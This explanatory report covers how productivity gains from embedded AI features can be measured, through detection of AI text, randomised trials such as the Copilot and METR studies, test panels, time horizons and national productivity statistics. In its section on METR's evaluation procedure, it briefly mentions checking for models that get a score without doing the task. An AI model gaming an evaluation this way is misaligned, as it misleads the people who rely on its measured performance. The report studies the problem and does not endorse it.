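| Nothing | 3.0% | 20% |
| In half of the AI-assisted documents, AI only completed short phrases and never added the word | 2.0% | 10% |
| Half of the AI documents with the word lose it when their authors edit them | 1.9% | 9% |
| A newer model uses the word in 6% of documents | 2.0% | 10% |
| A newer model uses the word in 16% of documents | 4.0% | 30% |
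| People pick up the word and use it in 2% of their own documents | 3.8% | 28% |

Light autocomplete is the most important case for embedded AI. A short suggestion is often what the author was about to type anyway, so it leaves no unusual words behind. For code, Daniotti and colleagues kept only functions in which a commit had changed more than 80% of the lines, which excludes most cases where AI finished a line or two in an existing function. AI that summarises an email thread or checks a calculation may leave no trace in the finished document.

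Writers who remove words typical of AI also lower the estimate of AI use. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that far more style words rose and then fell in frequency in scientific preprints in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods it examined. Writers may have started to avoid words known as signs of AI, but newer models may also use them less, and word counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

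A change of model can raise or lower the estimate of AI use. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that the word "together" became markedly rarer in papers and then rapidly more common, probably because older and newer models use it at different rates. An estimate based on that word would have shown AI use falling sharply and then recovering. The study of astronomy papers acknowledges that its method can't distinguish more use of AI from models that are harder to detect, so an unannounced model change could appear in these data as a change in the number of users.

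People who adopt AI's vocabulary cause the opposite error. This matters most for the excess-word method, whose estimate is a minimum only if people's own word habits haven't changed. Kobak and colleagues mention early evidence that people have begun to copy AI's words in speech, but expect the effect to be small and slow compared with direct use of AI. That was a reasonable guess for 2024, but it becomes less safe each year. The Korean study reports that none of its tests can separate a model's text from that of a person who learned the style from models.

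### Spreadsheets and internal documents

These methods need thousands of documents that researchers can read, including some from before 2022, and the writers must have had some choice of style. Scientific abstracts and public code meet these conditions. Office work mostly doesn't, because firms keep their emails, reports and code private. Spreadsheets would be difficult even with full access, because a formula that adds up a column and the correct total look the same whoever made the spreadsheet.

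The invented accounting firm could try the mixture method on its own letters. If staff send 1,000 letters a month and 30 contain the marker word, chance alone would typically move that count by about five in either direction, and the estimated AI share of 20% by about five percentage points. Using more marker words would make the estimate more precise, though letters that follow a standard template would still provide little evidence of who wrote them.

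When the stronger model arrives in month 7, staff keep twice as many of its words, so the estimate might rise. But it might fall if the new model rarely uses the words that made the old model's text detectable. Either way, the letters don't record how long they took to write.

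## How can the gain from one embedded feature be measured?

Measuring how much a feature changes people's work, including how much time it saves, requires an experiment that compares people who have it with people who don't. A separate test, which gives the same tasks to the old and new versions, measures how much more the product can do after its model changes. The results can differ because a product can improve at tasks that nobody gives it, and people can get more out of an unchanged product as they learn to use it.

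### Randomised rollout

In a randomised rollout, a company gives a feature to randomly chosen users and withholds it from the others for a while. The two groups should therefore be alike on average in skill, workload and enthusiasm for AI. Any later difference between them comes from the feature or from chance, and chance matters less in larger groups.

Not everyone who gets a feature uses it, so a trial can produce two answers. The effect of the offer is the difference between everyone who got the feature, including people who ignored it, and everyone who didn't. The effect on users is the change among people who use the feature because they got the offer:

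effect on users = effect of the offer / (share using it with the offer − share using it without)

Suppose offering the feature cuts task time by 1% on average, 25% of those offered it use it, and nobody else has access. The average reduction for users is then 1% / 0.25 = 4%. Comparing users with non-users would be simpler but less reliable, because people who take up a new tool may have been faster workers already.

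The division attributes the whole 1% to the quarter of people who use the feature, which is correct only if the offer doesn't affect the rest. Suppose the offer comes with a training session that also teaches keyboard shortcuts, and these save the non-users 0.4%. The non-users' saving then accounts for 0.3 points of the 1% (0.75 × 0.4), and the users' saving is 0.7 / 0.25, or 2.8%. The feature can also affect the comparison group. If AI-drafted emails are longer and everyone in the office has to read them, the people without the feature slow down, and the trial overstates the gain.

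An employer deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs to know the effect of offering the assistant, while an employee deciding whether to use it needs to know the effect on users. In the invented accounting firm, half the staff use the assistant, so the effect on users is twice the effect of the offer. The effect of the offer is 2% in the first six months and 4% after the stronger model arrives, and the effect on users is 4% and then 8%. A trial that ended in month 6 would measure only the earlier effects, and people might still be quoting them a year later.

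### Copilot in 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind in ordinary office software. Microsoft recruited 66 large firms and 7,137 of their workers between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery gave half the workers a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the firms agreed to keep that assignment for six months. The researchers, three of whom worked at Microsoft, used the company's telemetry to compare how each person's weeks changed.

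| Hours per week | Average before | Effect of the offer | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email in Outlook | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Blocks of 30 minutes or more without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Meetings in Teams | 5.2 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Writing in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (could be chance) | +0.2 (could be chance) |

Regular users here are people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The 3.6 hours, a 31% cut in their email time, assumes that people who used it less often saved nothing. That probably isn't true, because over 90% of the people with a licence tried Copilot at least once. Dividing the 1.3 hours among everyone who ever used it gives about 1.4 hours each, or somewhat more because some people in the comparison group also got licences. The saving for regular users is probably between 1.4 and 3.6 hours.

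People used Copilot most in Teams, where it can summarise meetings, yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email without anyone else's help, but need colleagues to agree to shorter meetings. The median worker in the trial had only one close colleague with a licence. Effects were not significantly different among people with more licensed close colleagues, but even in that group only 37% of close colleagues had access. A trial in which so few close colleagues have licences can't show what happens when a vendor switches a feature on for a whole company.

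Telemetry also limits what the trial can establish. According to a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), the researchers could not see the content people produced, so they could study how workers used their time but not the quality of the work. Email time is also approximate, because a session continues until 15 minutes pass without the person opening another message. Someone who switches from checking email all day to handling it in two batches may record less email time without reading any faster. People replied to about as many email threads as before, so they weren't just neglecting their inboxes.

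Use varied between firms, from 6% of weeks at the lowest to 75% at the highest. A person's firm predicted their use better than their industry or how they had worked before the trial did. Two firms that buy the same feature can therefore expect quite different results.

The accounting firm couldn't get a reliable answer by repeating this trial with 50 staff. In the Copilot trial, weekly email time had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 6.8 hours across people. With 25 people in each group, chance alone would typically make the groups differ by about 1.9 hours, which is more than twice the 0.8 hours in 2% of a 40-hour week. Comparing each person with their own earlier weeks, as Dillon and colleagues did, reduces this variation, but 50 people would still be very few.

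### Seven tests on a shopping platform

Vendors and online shops can run much larger trials because their users don't have to sign up for anything. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, studied seven randomised tests on a large international shopping platform between September 2023 and June 2024. The platform added generative AI to processes it already had, mostly in the background. Here are five of the tests:

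| Process | What the comparison group got | Customers | Result of adding AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | 44,614 | Sales up 16.3% |
| Searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation of the search | 1.8 million | Sales up about 2–3% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | 4.8 million | Sales up about 2–3% |
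| Contesting disputed card payments | Human agents | About 30,000 | Success rate up 15% |
| Live customer support | English-speaking agents with no translation | About 200,000 | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the comparison group. The 16.3% gain came from having a chatbot rather than nobody to ask. A chatbot that replaced good human staff might have raised sales much less, or even lowered them. The platform's managers had also picked the processes that looked most promising. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two were its consultants.

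The other two tests were of AI-written push messages and of titles for Google advertisements. The effects in advertising ranged down to no detectable change in sales, which doesn't rule out a real change. The push-message test covered 13.7 million customers on one day, but spending varied so much, with a standard deviation about 50 times the average, that the margin of error was still around 5% either way. Only about 40% of the customers in the AI group received AI-written messages, so by the division above, a 5% difference between the groups would mean a 12.5% difference among the people who received them.

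### Trials with programmers

Fang and colleagues contrast their results with earlier estimates of gains of about 15% in customer support and 55.8% in coding. The coding figure comes from a controlled test of GitHub Copilot, an AI feature in programmers' editors. Dillon and colleagues point out that people in such tests work on a single task that suits the tool. In early 2025, METR, an AI evaluation organisation, found the opposite effect when experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, and the tasks with AI took 19% longer (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

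The two findings are compatible. Someone writing a small program from scratch can gain a lot from a tool that knows the common patterns. A developer who has maintained a project for years already knows where everything is, and has to check AI code against requirements that may exist only in her head. The second situation is closer to most paid work, but it is still narrow, and the tools have changed a lot since.

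In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had been in the first study now took 18% less time with AI than without it, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and the one for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving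 is 23%, but if she leaves the last four out, the trial will show 5%.

Timing tasks had also become harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded for a task no longer measured the same thing as in early 2025. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

A reanalysis supports part of METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the sample and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%. If developers can partly predict where AI will help, AI would probably have sped up the tasks they held back more than the ones they submitted.

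An alternative is to ask people how much they gain from AI. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made them a median of three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value among the groups surveyed. METR suspects that they had in mind its earlier findings that people misjudge their gains from AI.

Records of finished work are another substitute for a comparison group. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the changes in a public OpenAI code project. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken more than 24 hours to write unaided. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per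 day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that a line of code was worth as much as before, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Both estimates suggest gains far above the 4% and 18% in the trial, but their accuracy depends on how well a model's judgement or a count of lines can replace the missing comparison group.

All of these trials tested products that vendors have since replaced. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, and METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI now. The Copilot results predate the version that can edit documents directly, and the shopping platform went from a handful of AI applications in 2023 to more than 60 by 2025. The measured effects are therefore poor guides to the size of effects in late 2026. Other findings should hold for longer, such as that use varies widely between firms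 and that work people have to coordinate changes slowly.

Refusal is less of a problem with embedded features, because few people would turn down an office suite over one missing feature. A vendor can also test a model change by moving a random half of its accounts to the new model a month before the others. This would directly measure what the new model adds to people's work. Only the vendor can run such a trial, because it controls which accounts get which model.

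### A test panel for the product

Someone outside the vendor can still measure what the product does by using a test panel, which is a fixed set of realistic tasks that a tester runs through the product itself at regular intervals. It works like a price survey in which people check the same shopping list at the same shops every month.

The accounting firm could build a panel of tasks from 60 past jobs, with the names removed. In one, the assistant would match 200 payments to invoices and find 12 planted errors. In another, it would answer a client's tax question from a folder of documents. On the first of every month, an employee would run each task five times through the kind of account everyone else uses. She would save every output and record the date, software version, licence, country, settings and any model name shown.

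The repetition matters because these systems don't give the same answer every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the firm's assistant behaved similarly and succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its score would be about 50%, and luck would typically move it by 1.7 points a month:

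20 tasks always right = 100 successes

20 tasks never right = 0 successes

20 mixed tasks × 5 runs = 50 successes on average, give or take 5

score = 150 / 300 = 50%, give or take 5 / 300 = 1.7 points

A rise to 60% in month 7 would be far too large to be due to chance, so it would show that the product had become better at these 60 tasks. It would be weaker evidence that the product had become better at accounting in general, because 60 tasks are a small sample of the firm's work.

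The score can also jump when the vendor hasn't changed the model. The vendor might have rewritten the hidden instructions sent with each request, improved document search, or raised a length limit. This hardly matters to the firm, since all of these are gains in the product. A tester who wants to isolate the model can run the same tasks directly on a dated version of it, if the developer offers one. It also helps to include a model that can't change, such as one downloaded to the firm's own computer. If that model's score moves, the graders or the test set-up must have changed.

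When a model changes but keeps the same name, the change can be hard to interpret even if testers detect it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In their first test, its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. But every number in that test was prime, so a model that had only become more likely to answer no would seem to have lost the skill. On a mix of prime and non-prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which was still a large drop. Part of an apparent decline in coding came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. The marks stopped the code from running as written, but a product built on the model could have removed them.

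The firm can use the saved outputs to help estimate time savings, which a success rate doesn't measure. After month 7, it could give its accountants a mixture of old and new drafts in random order, without saying which was which, and time how long they took to finish each job. It could include some jobs with no draft as a baseline. If the jobs took 20% less time than the baseline with the old drafts and 40% less with the new ones, the firm would have the two figures it needs to calculate its gain, even though the old model no longer exists. This works for single drafts but not for long exchanges, in which the assistant's next answer depends on what the person typed.

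### Why a model's score doesn't settle the matter

Model developers and independent testers publish benchmark scores for new models, sometimes within days of release. These scores don't directly measure the product's gain, because the vendor adds a lot to the model and takes some things away.

- Tools: a model that can search the firm's ledger can do jobs that the same model can't do in an empty chat window.
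- Context: the product decides which emails or pages the model gets to see, and a strong model will still give a wrong answer if the product supplies the wrong file.
- Limits: a vendor that pays by the token has a reason to cap the length of the work, or to send easy-looking requests to a cheaper model.
- Safeguards: a filter that blocks some requests can also block legitimate ones, such as an accountant's questions about how a fraud was carried out.

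METR's procedure suggests how much these choices matter. Before testing a model, METR's staff try it on a small separate set of tasks, choose the software that lets it use tools, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run each task six times, check whether the model had enough tokens, and look for cases where it got the score without doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. The result is close to what the model can do when experts set it up, whereas an accountant gets whatever the vendor has set up.

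### How long a task can a model complete?

METR expresses capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half of the time. METR's staff time skilled people on a set of software tasks, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

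Log-odds are another way to write a probability. Zero means 50%, +1 means about 73% and −1 means about 27%. Suppose a model's log-odds of success are a − b log₂(t), where t is the task time in hours, a is 3 and b is 1. Each doubling of the time then lowers the log-odds by 1. They reach zero at 8 hours, which is three doublings of one hour, so the model's time horizon for 50% success is 8 hours. The model would succeed on about 73% of 4-hour tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success would be about 3 hours.

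*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In the 20 months from March 2025, the time horizon of the best public models rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily make a particular product twice as useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose with length elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold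 increases. For the accounting firm, a longer horizon would probably make little difference to a 20-minute letter, but it might make a two-day audit file possible if the office suite let the assistant work for that long.

The trend is also more certain than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which the human failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

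A more basic difference from most office work is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models came closer, at "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Much of what an accountant does, such as deciding what to tell a worried client, is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a bug.

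Model developers' own data show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents perform in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons were themselves estimated from other test scores, so these multiples are rough, but the direction of the gap agrees with METR's finding that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

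### Full marks, leaked tasks and closed doors

A panel stops being useful once the product gets nearly everything right, a problem known as saturation. If the assistant scores 97% in month 6, a better model could add at most 3 points. METR's task set ran into this problem in early 2026. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model failed too few of the long tasks. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its November report needed harder tasks.

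Adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of expert work to get two human timings per task. New tasks can also change the measured trend. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It found that horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on the old set, but every 131 days on the new one. A panel that replaces its tasks should therefore run both sets side by side for a few months to check whether a higher score reflects a better product or just easier tasks.

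Tasks can also leak into training data, and a model that has seen the answers will score well without being more capable. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and when it tests freely downloadable models on another company's computers, it requires that company not to retain the data. Someone who tests an office suite through an ordinary account may not be able to get that promise, and every monthly run sends the vendor the whole panel again. One remedy is to write a few new tasks of the same kind for each run. If the score on the old tasks rises from 50% to 70% but the score on new versions of them is only 60%, about half of the apparent gain may come from leakage.

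Contracts can also restrict such tests. Commercial database licences have long included terms, known as DeWitt clauses, that forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. A vendor of AI features could use similar terms, or treat 300 automated requests in a morning as a breach of its fair-use rules. A firm that runs its panel by hand and keeps the results private would face little risk, but nobody else could use the results.

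Even testers invited by a developer may be unable to publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, while a product's users usually can't learn even that much about the model behind a feature.

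## Why are the gains so hard to see in productivity statistics?

Trials and test panels measure AI one product at a time, while national productivity statistics cover all products together. If AI saves people time across the economy, that should eventually appear in the national statistics. The main measure is labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes.

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Why AI is raising worker productivity* quotes him in describing the same puzzle with AI. For computers, the puzzle, known as the Solow paradox, lasted several more years. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) reports that American labour productivity grew by 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994 and by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004,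 then slowed to 1.3%. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggest that AI may now be where computers were in the mid-1990s. That may be right, but at this stage the statistics would look the same whether the boom is delayed or the effect is small.

### The figures at the end of 2026

American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. The December edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in businesses outside farming at 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, and was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

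AI probably didn't start the recent pickup in productivity growth. Syverson's essay *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026) dates the pickup from mid-2022, when AI investment was still small. People were then changing jobs and starting businesses at unusual rates, which fits the timing better than AI does. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, Federal Reserve, 2026) finds that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that were present before generative AI spread.

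Some of the pickup in productivity may also come from running people and machines harder. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect. By that measure, labour productivity rose 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, compared with 2.8% in the first official estimate. The adjustment is itself an estimate, so the true figure could be well above 0.2%.

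If AI were already raising productivity, the gains should appear first in the industries that use it most. Productivity growth does look unusual in the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.2% in the economy as a whole. The sector has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest increase is about 6 percentage points above average.

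The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the blog's data imply output of about $585,000 per worker in early 2024, against $143,000 across the economy. The sector therefore accounts for roughly 7% of output, so an extra 6 percentage points of growth in the sector would add about 0.4 points to national growth (0.07 × 6). This estimate is probably a little high because the data use constant prices, which give extra weight to a sector whose prices have fallen.

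It isn't clear how much of the growth comes from using AI. Carollo and colleagues note that companies that build AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so some of the growth may come from selling AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), workers in the information industry said in late 2024 that AI saved them 2.6% of their hours, the most of any industry. Even if that saving had doubled over the following year, the increase would explain less than half of the 6 points.

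Comparisons across all industries give weaker results. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted industries into three groups by exposure to AI and found faster productivity growth in the more exposed ones, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady over time. Syverson found that productivity growth had sped up more since 2019 in sectors with more AI use by 2025, though with so few sectors the pattern could be chance. Retail productivity growth sped up a lot despite little AI use. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient case puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice". Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, also found faster growth in industries that use more AI, but they traced most of the national pickup to a small set of industries, and AI use explained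 little of it.

None of these researchers could look up AI's contribution directly, because the US national accounts have no line for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*).

### From hours saved to growth

The best-known estimate of time saved comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of American workers. It asks people who used generative AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In November 2024, users reported saving an average of 5.4% of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use AI, the saving was 1.4%. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the newest figure, 2.17% for the second quarter of 2026.

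If people produce the same amount in fewer hours, then:

rise in labour productivity = 1 / (1 − share of hours saved) − 1

A saving of 1.4% raises productivity by 1.4%, and a saving of 2.17% raises it by 2.2%. But each is a one-off rise in the level. If AI saves 2.17% of hours this year and 2.17% next year, it adds nothing to next year's growth. What matters for growth is how fast the saving increases:

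- If the 1.4% built up over the two years after ChatGPT's release, it added 0.7 points a year.
- Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the saving rose from 1.41% to 2.17%, which is 0.76 points in a year and a half, or about 0.5 points a year.

Those additions assume that all the saved time turns into more output or shorter hours. In the invented accounting firm, the assistant saves 4% of staff hours after the vendor installs the stronger model. The effect on measured productivity depends on what people do with the time:

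| Use of the saved time | Hours | Output | Measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm cuts paid hours | −4% | No change | +4.2% |
| Staff serve more clients | No change | +4.2% | +4.2% |
| Staff work at an easier pace | No change | No change | No change |
| Staff check accounts more carefully | No change | Same number of accounts, fewer errors | No change, unless statisticians adjust for quality |

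The St. Louis Fed article raises the possibility that workers keep the time they save, which would make their lives better without affecting productivity. If salaried staff leave early on full pay, the statistics may miss the reduction in hours, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' main source for hours is a survey of employers that records hours paid.

Some evidence suggests that people work less. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that AI cut users' working time by an average of 3.8%, equivalent to 1.4% across the whole workforce. About half of users saved almost no time, a small group saved more than 20%, and a few worked longer than before.

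If half of the recent increase in saved time turned into output or shorter hours, AI would be adding about 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would be valuable, but small compared with the normal variation in productivity growth.

### Noise and revisions

According to the March edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), annual productivity growth from 2021 to 2025 was 2.1%, −1.5%, 2.0%, 3.0% and 2.2%. Quarterly growth varied even more, with annualized rates of −0.9%, 4.2%, 5.2% and 2.8% in the four quarters of 2025.

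If growth typically varies by one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, a 16-year average has a margin of error of about half a point (2 × 1 / √16). An extra 0.5 points a year would therefore take about 16 years to stand out from chance, and an extra 0.25 points would take about 64. Economists can get an answer sooner by comparing industries or adjusting for the business cycle than by using the national series alone.

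The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises its figures after publishing them. It first reported productivity growth of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026, then raised this to 4.9% a month later, mostly because its estimate of output went up. Its estimate of growth over the year rose from 2.1%, as reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is more than half the size of AI's possible yearly contribution.

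Revisions can change productivity figures from years earlier. In March 2026, the Bureau raised its estimate of average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mainly because it lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. Over six years, the difference adds up to about 1.2%, nearly as much as the time workers said AI was saving them in late 2024.

In February 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that an AI take-off was finally visible in the latest numbers, after a revision cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 (Fortune, 2026). Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, but the Bureau's March figures, which include revised job numbers, show that productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on jobs, productivity or inflation.

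It is hard to judge AI's effect on productivity from one quarter of data. In the summer of 2026, for example, productivity grew at its fastest rate in six years, while Harvard's tracker showed a fall in the share of work hours spent using generative AI.

Noise would make a gain of this size hard to detect, but it doesn't explain why the gain isn't larger. Economists have offered four explanations: AI doesn't help much, people use it for too little of their work, firms have to reorganise before they benefit, or official statistics miss some of what AI helps to produce.

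### What executives say

Evidence that the gains are small comes from the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which also produced the 78% adoption rate for American firms. Between November 2025 and January 2026, nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia answered the same questions about AI's effect on their firms. Most were chief executives, finance directors or other senior managers. Researchers recruited the American and British participants by telephone to confirm their identities.

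On average, 89% said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The paper's abstract gives this as "over 80%", which is why summaries differ. The executives were more hopeful about the next three years:

| | No effect, past three years | Average effect expected, next three years |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | +2.3% |
| Britain | 89% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 91% | +0.9% |
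| Australia | 79% | +0.9% |
| All four | 89% | +1.4% |

The average productivity gain so far was 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. At about the same time, American workers reported that AI saved 2% of all work hours, around seven times the productivity gain American executives reported.

Part of that gap could come from the form of the question. Executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted a small gain (under 5%) as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5% and "no impact" as zero. An executive whose firm has gained 1% might easily choose "no impact". If every firm that reported "no impact" had gained 1%, the average would be about 1.2% instead of 0.29%. The survey also defined productivity as sales per employee, so a firm with the same staff and sales but shorter hours would show no gain.

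Executives may also not know that their staff are saving time. The accounting firm's managing partner could see the same clients, staff and fees as last year and reasonably answer that AI has made no difference, even though the staff have an easier week. So the survey is better evidence that firms aren't turning saved time into extra sales than that people aren't saving time.

In a different survey, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*) report that executives at American firms perceived larger gains from AI than were measured. Executives can therefore overestimate the gains as well as underestimate them.

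Gains on individual tasks can also shrink before they reach a firm's sales. Soto and colleagues point out that a 10% improvement on one task may do little for a firm if another task is causing the delay. If the accounting firm drafts its letters faster but one partner must still approve them all, clients may receive them no sooner. Frey describes a "verification tax", the time people spend checking AI's output. If a draft saves 30 minutes and takes 20 minutes to check, the net saving is 10 minutes. A better model would reduce checking time only if people trusted it enough to check less.

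### How much work involves AI

Workers' answers suggest that AI helps a good deal when they use it, but they don't use it for much of their work. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work*, by the second quarter of 2026 workers used generative AI during 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours, or about 20 minutes per hour of use. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

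If each hour of AI use keeps saving 20 minutes, the share of work hours spent using AI would have to rise by about 3 percentage points a year to add one percentage point to annual productivity growth. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, that share rose by just over one point a year. Limited use is therefore a better explanation than weak tools for why the gains are hard to see, provided that workers' estimates of the time saved are roughly right. Those estimates may well be too high, since METR has found that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

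The time saved per user has hardly changed, even though models have improved a lot. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used AI in the previous week, so a saving of 2.17% across all workers means about 5.5% for each user, compared with 5.4% in November 2024. Newer users may save less than early adopters and bring down the average. The survey's highest answer option is also only "more than 4 additional hours". In late 2024, when the option was four hours or more, 20.5% of users already chose it. Someone whose saving has since grown from five hours to ten would give the same answer. A stronger model could therefore help the heaviest users most without changing the survey result.

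### The J-curve

Even firms that use AI heavily may have to reorganise before they benefit. Syverson's essay explains that to get the most from a technology with many uses, firms have to train people and redesign how they work. This work takes staff time but creates something useful for years, such as a better procedure. If the same staff had put up an office building, statisticians would count the building as output, but they mostly don't count the procedure. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call the resulting pattern in the statistics the productivity J-curve.

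Suppose instead that each of the accounting firm's 50 staff normally does $100,000 of client work a year. In year 1, two of them stop serving clients and spend the year redesigning the firm's work around AI. In year 2 they return, and the new procedures let everyone do 6% more client work.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff serving clients | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Client work | $5.0 million | $4.8 million | $5.3 million |
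| New procedures, valued at their cost | 0 | $0.2 million | 0 |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $96,000 | $106,000 |
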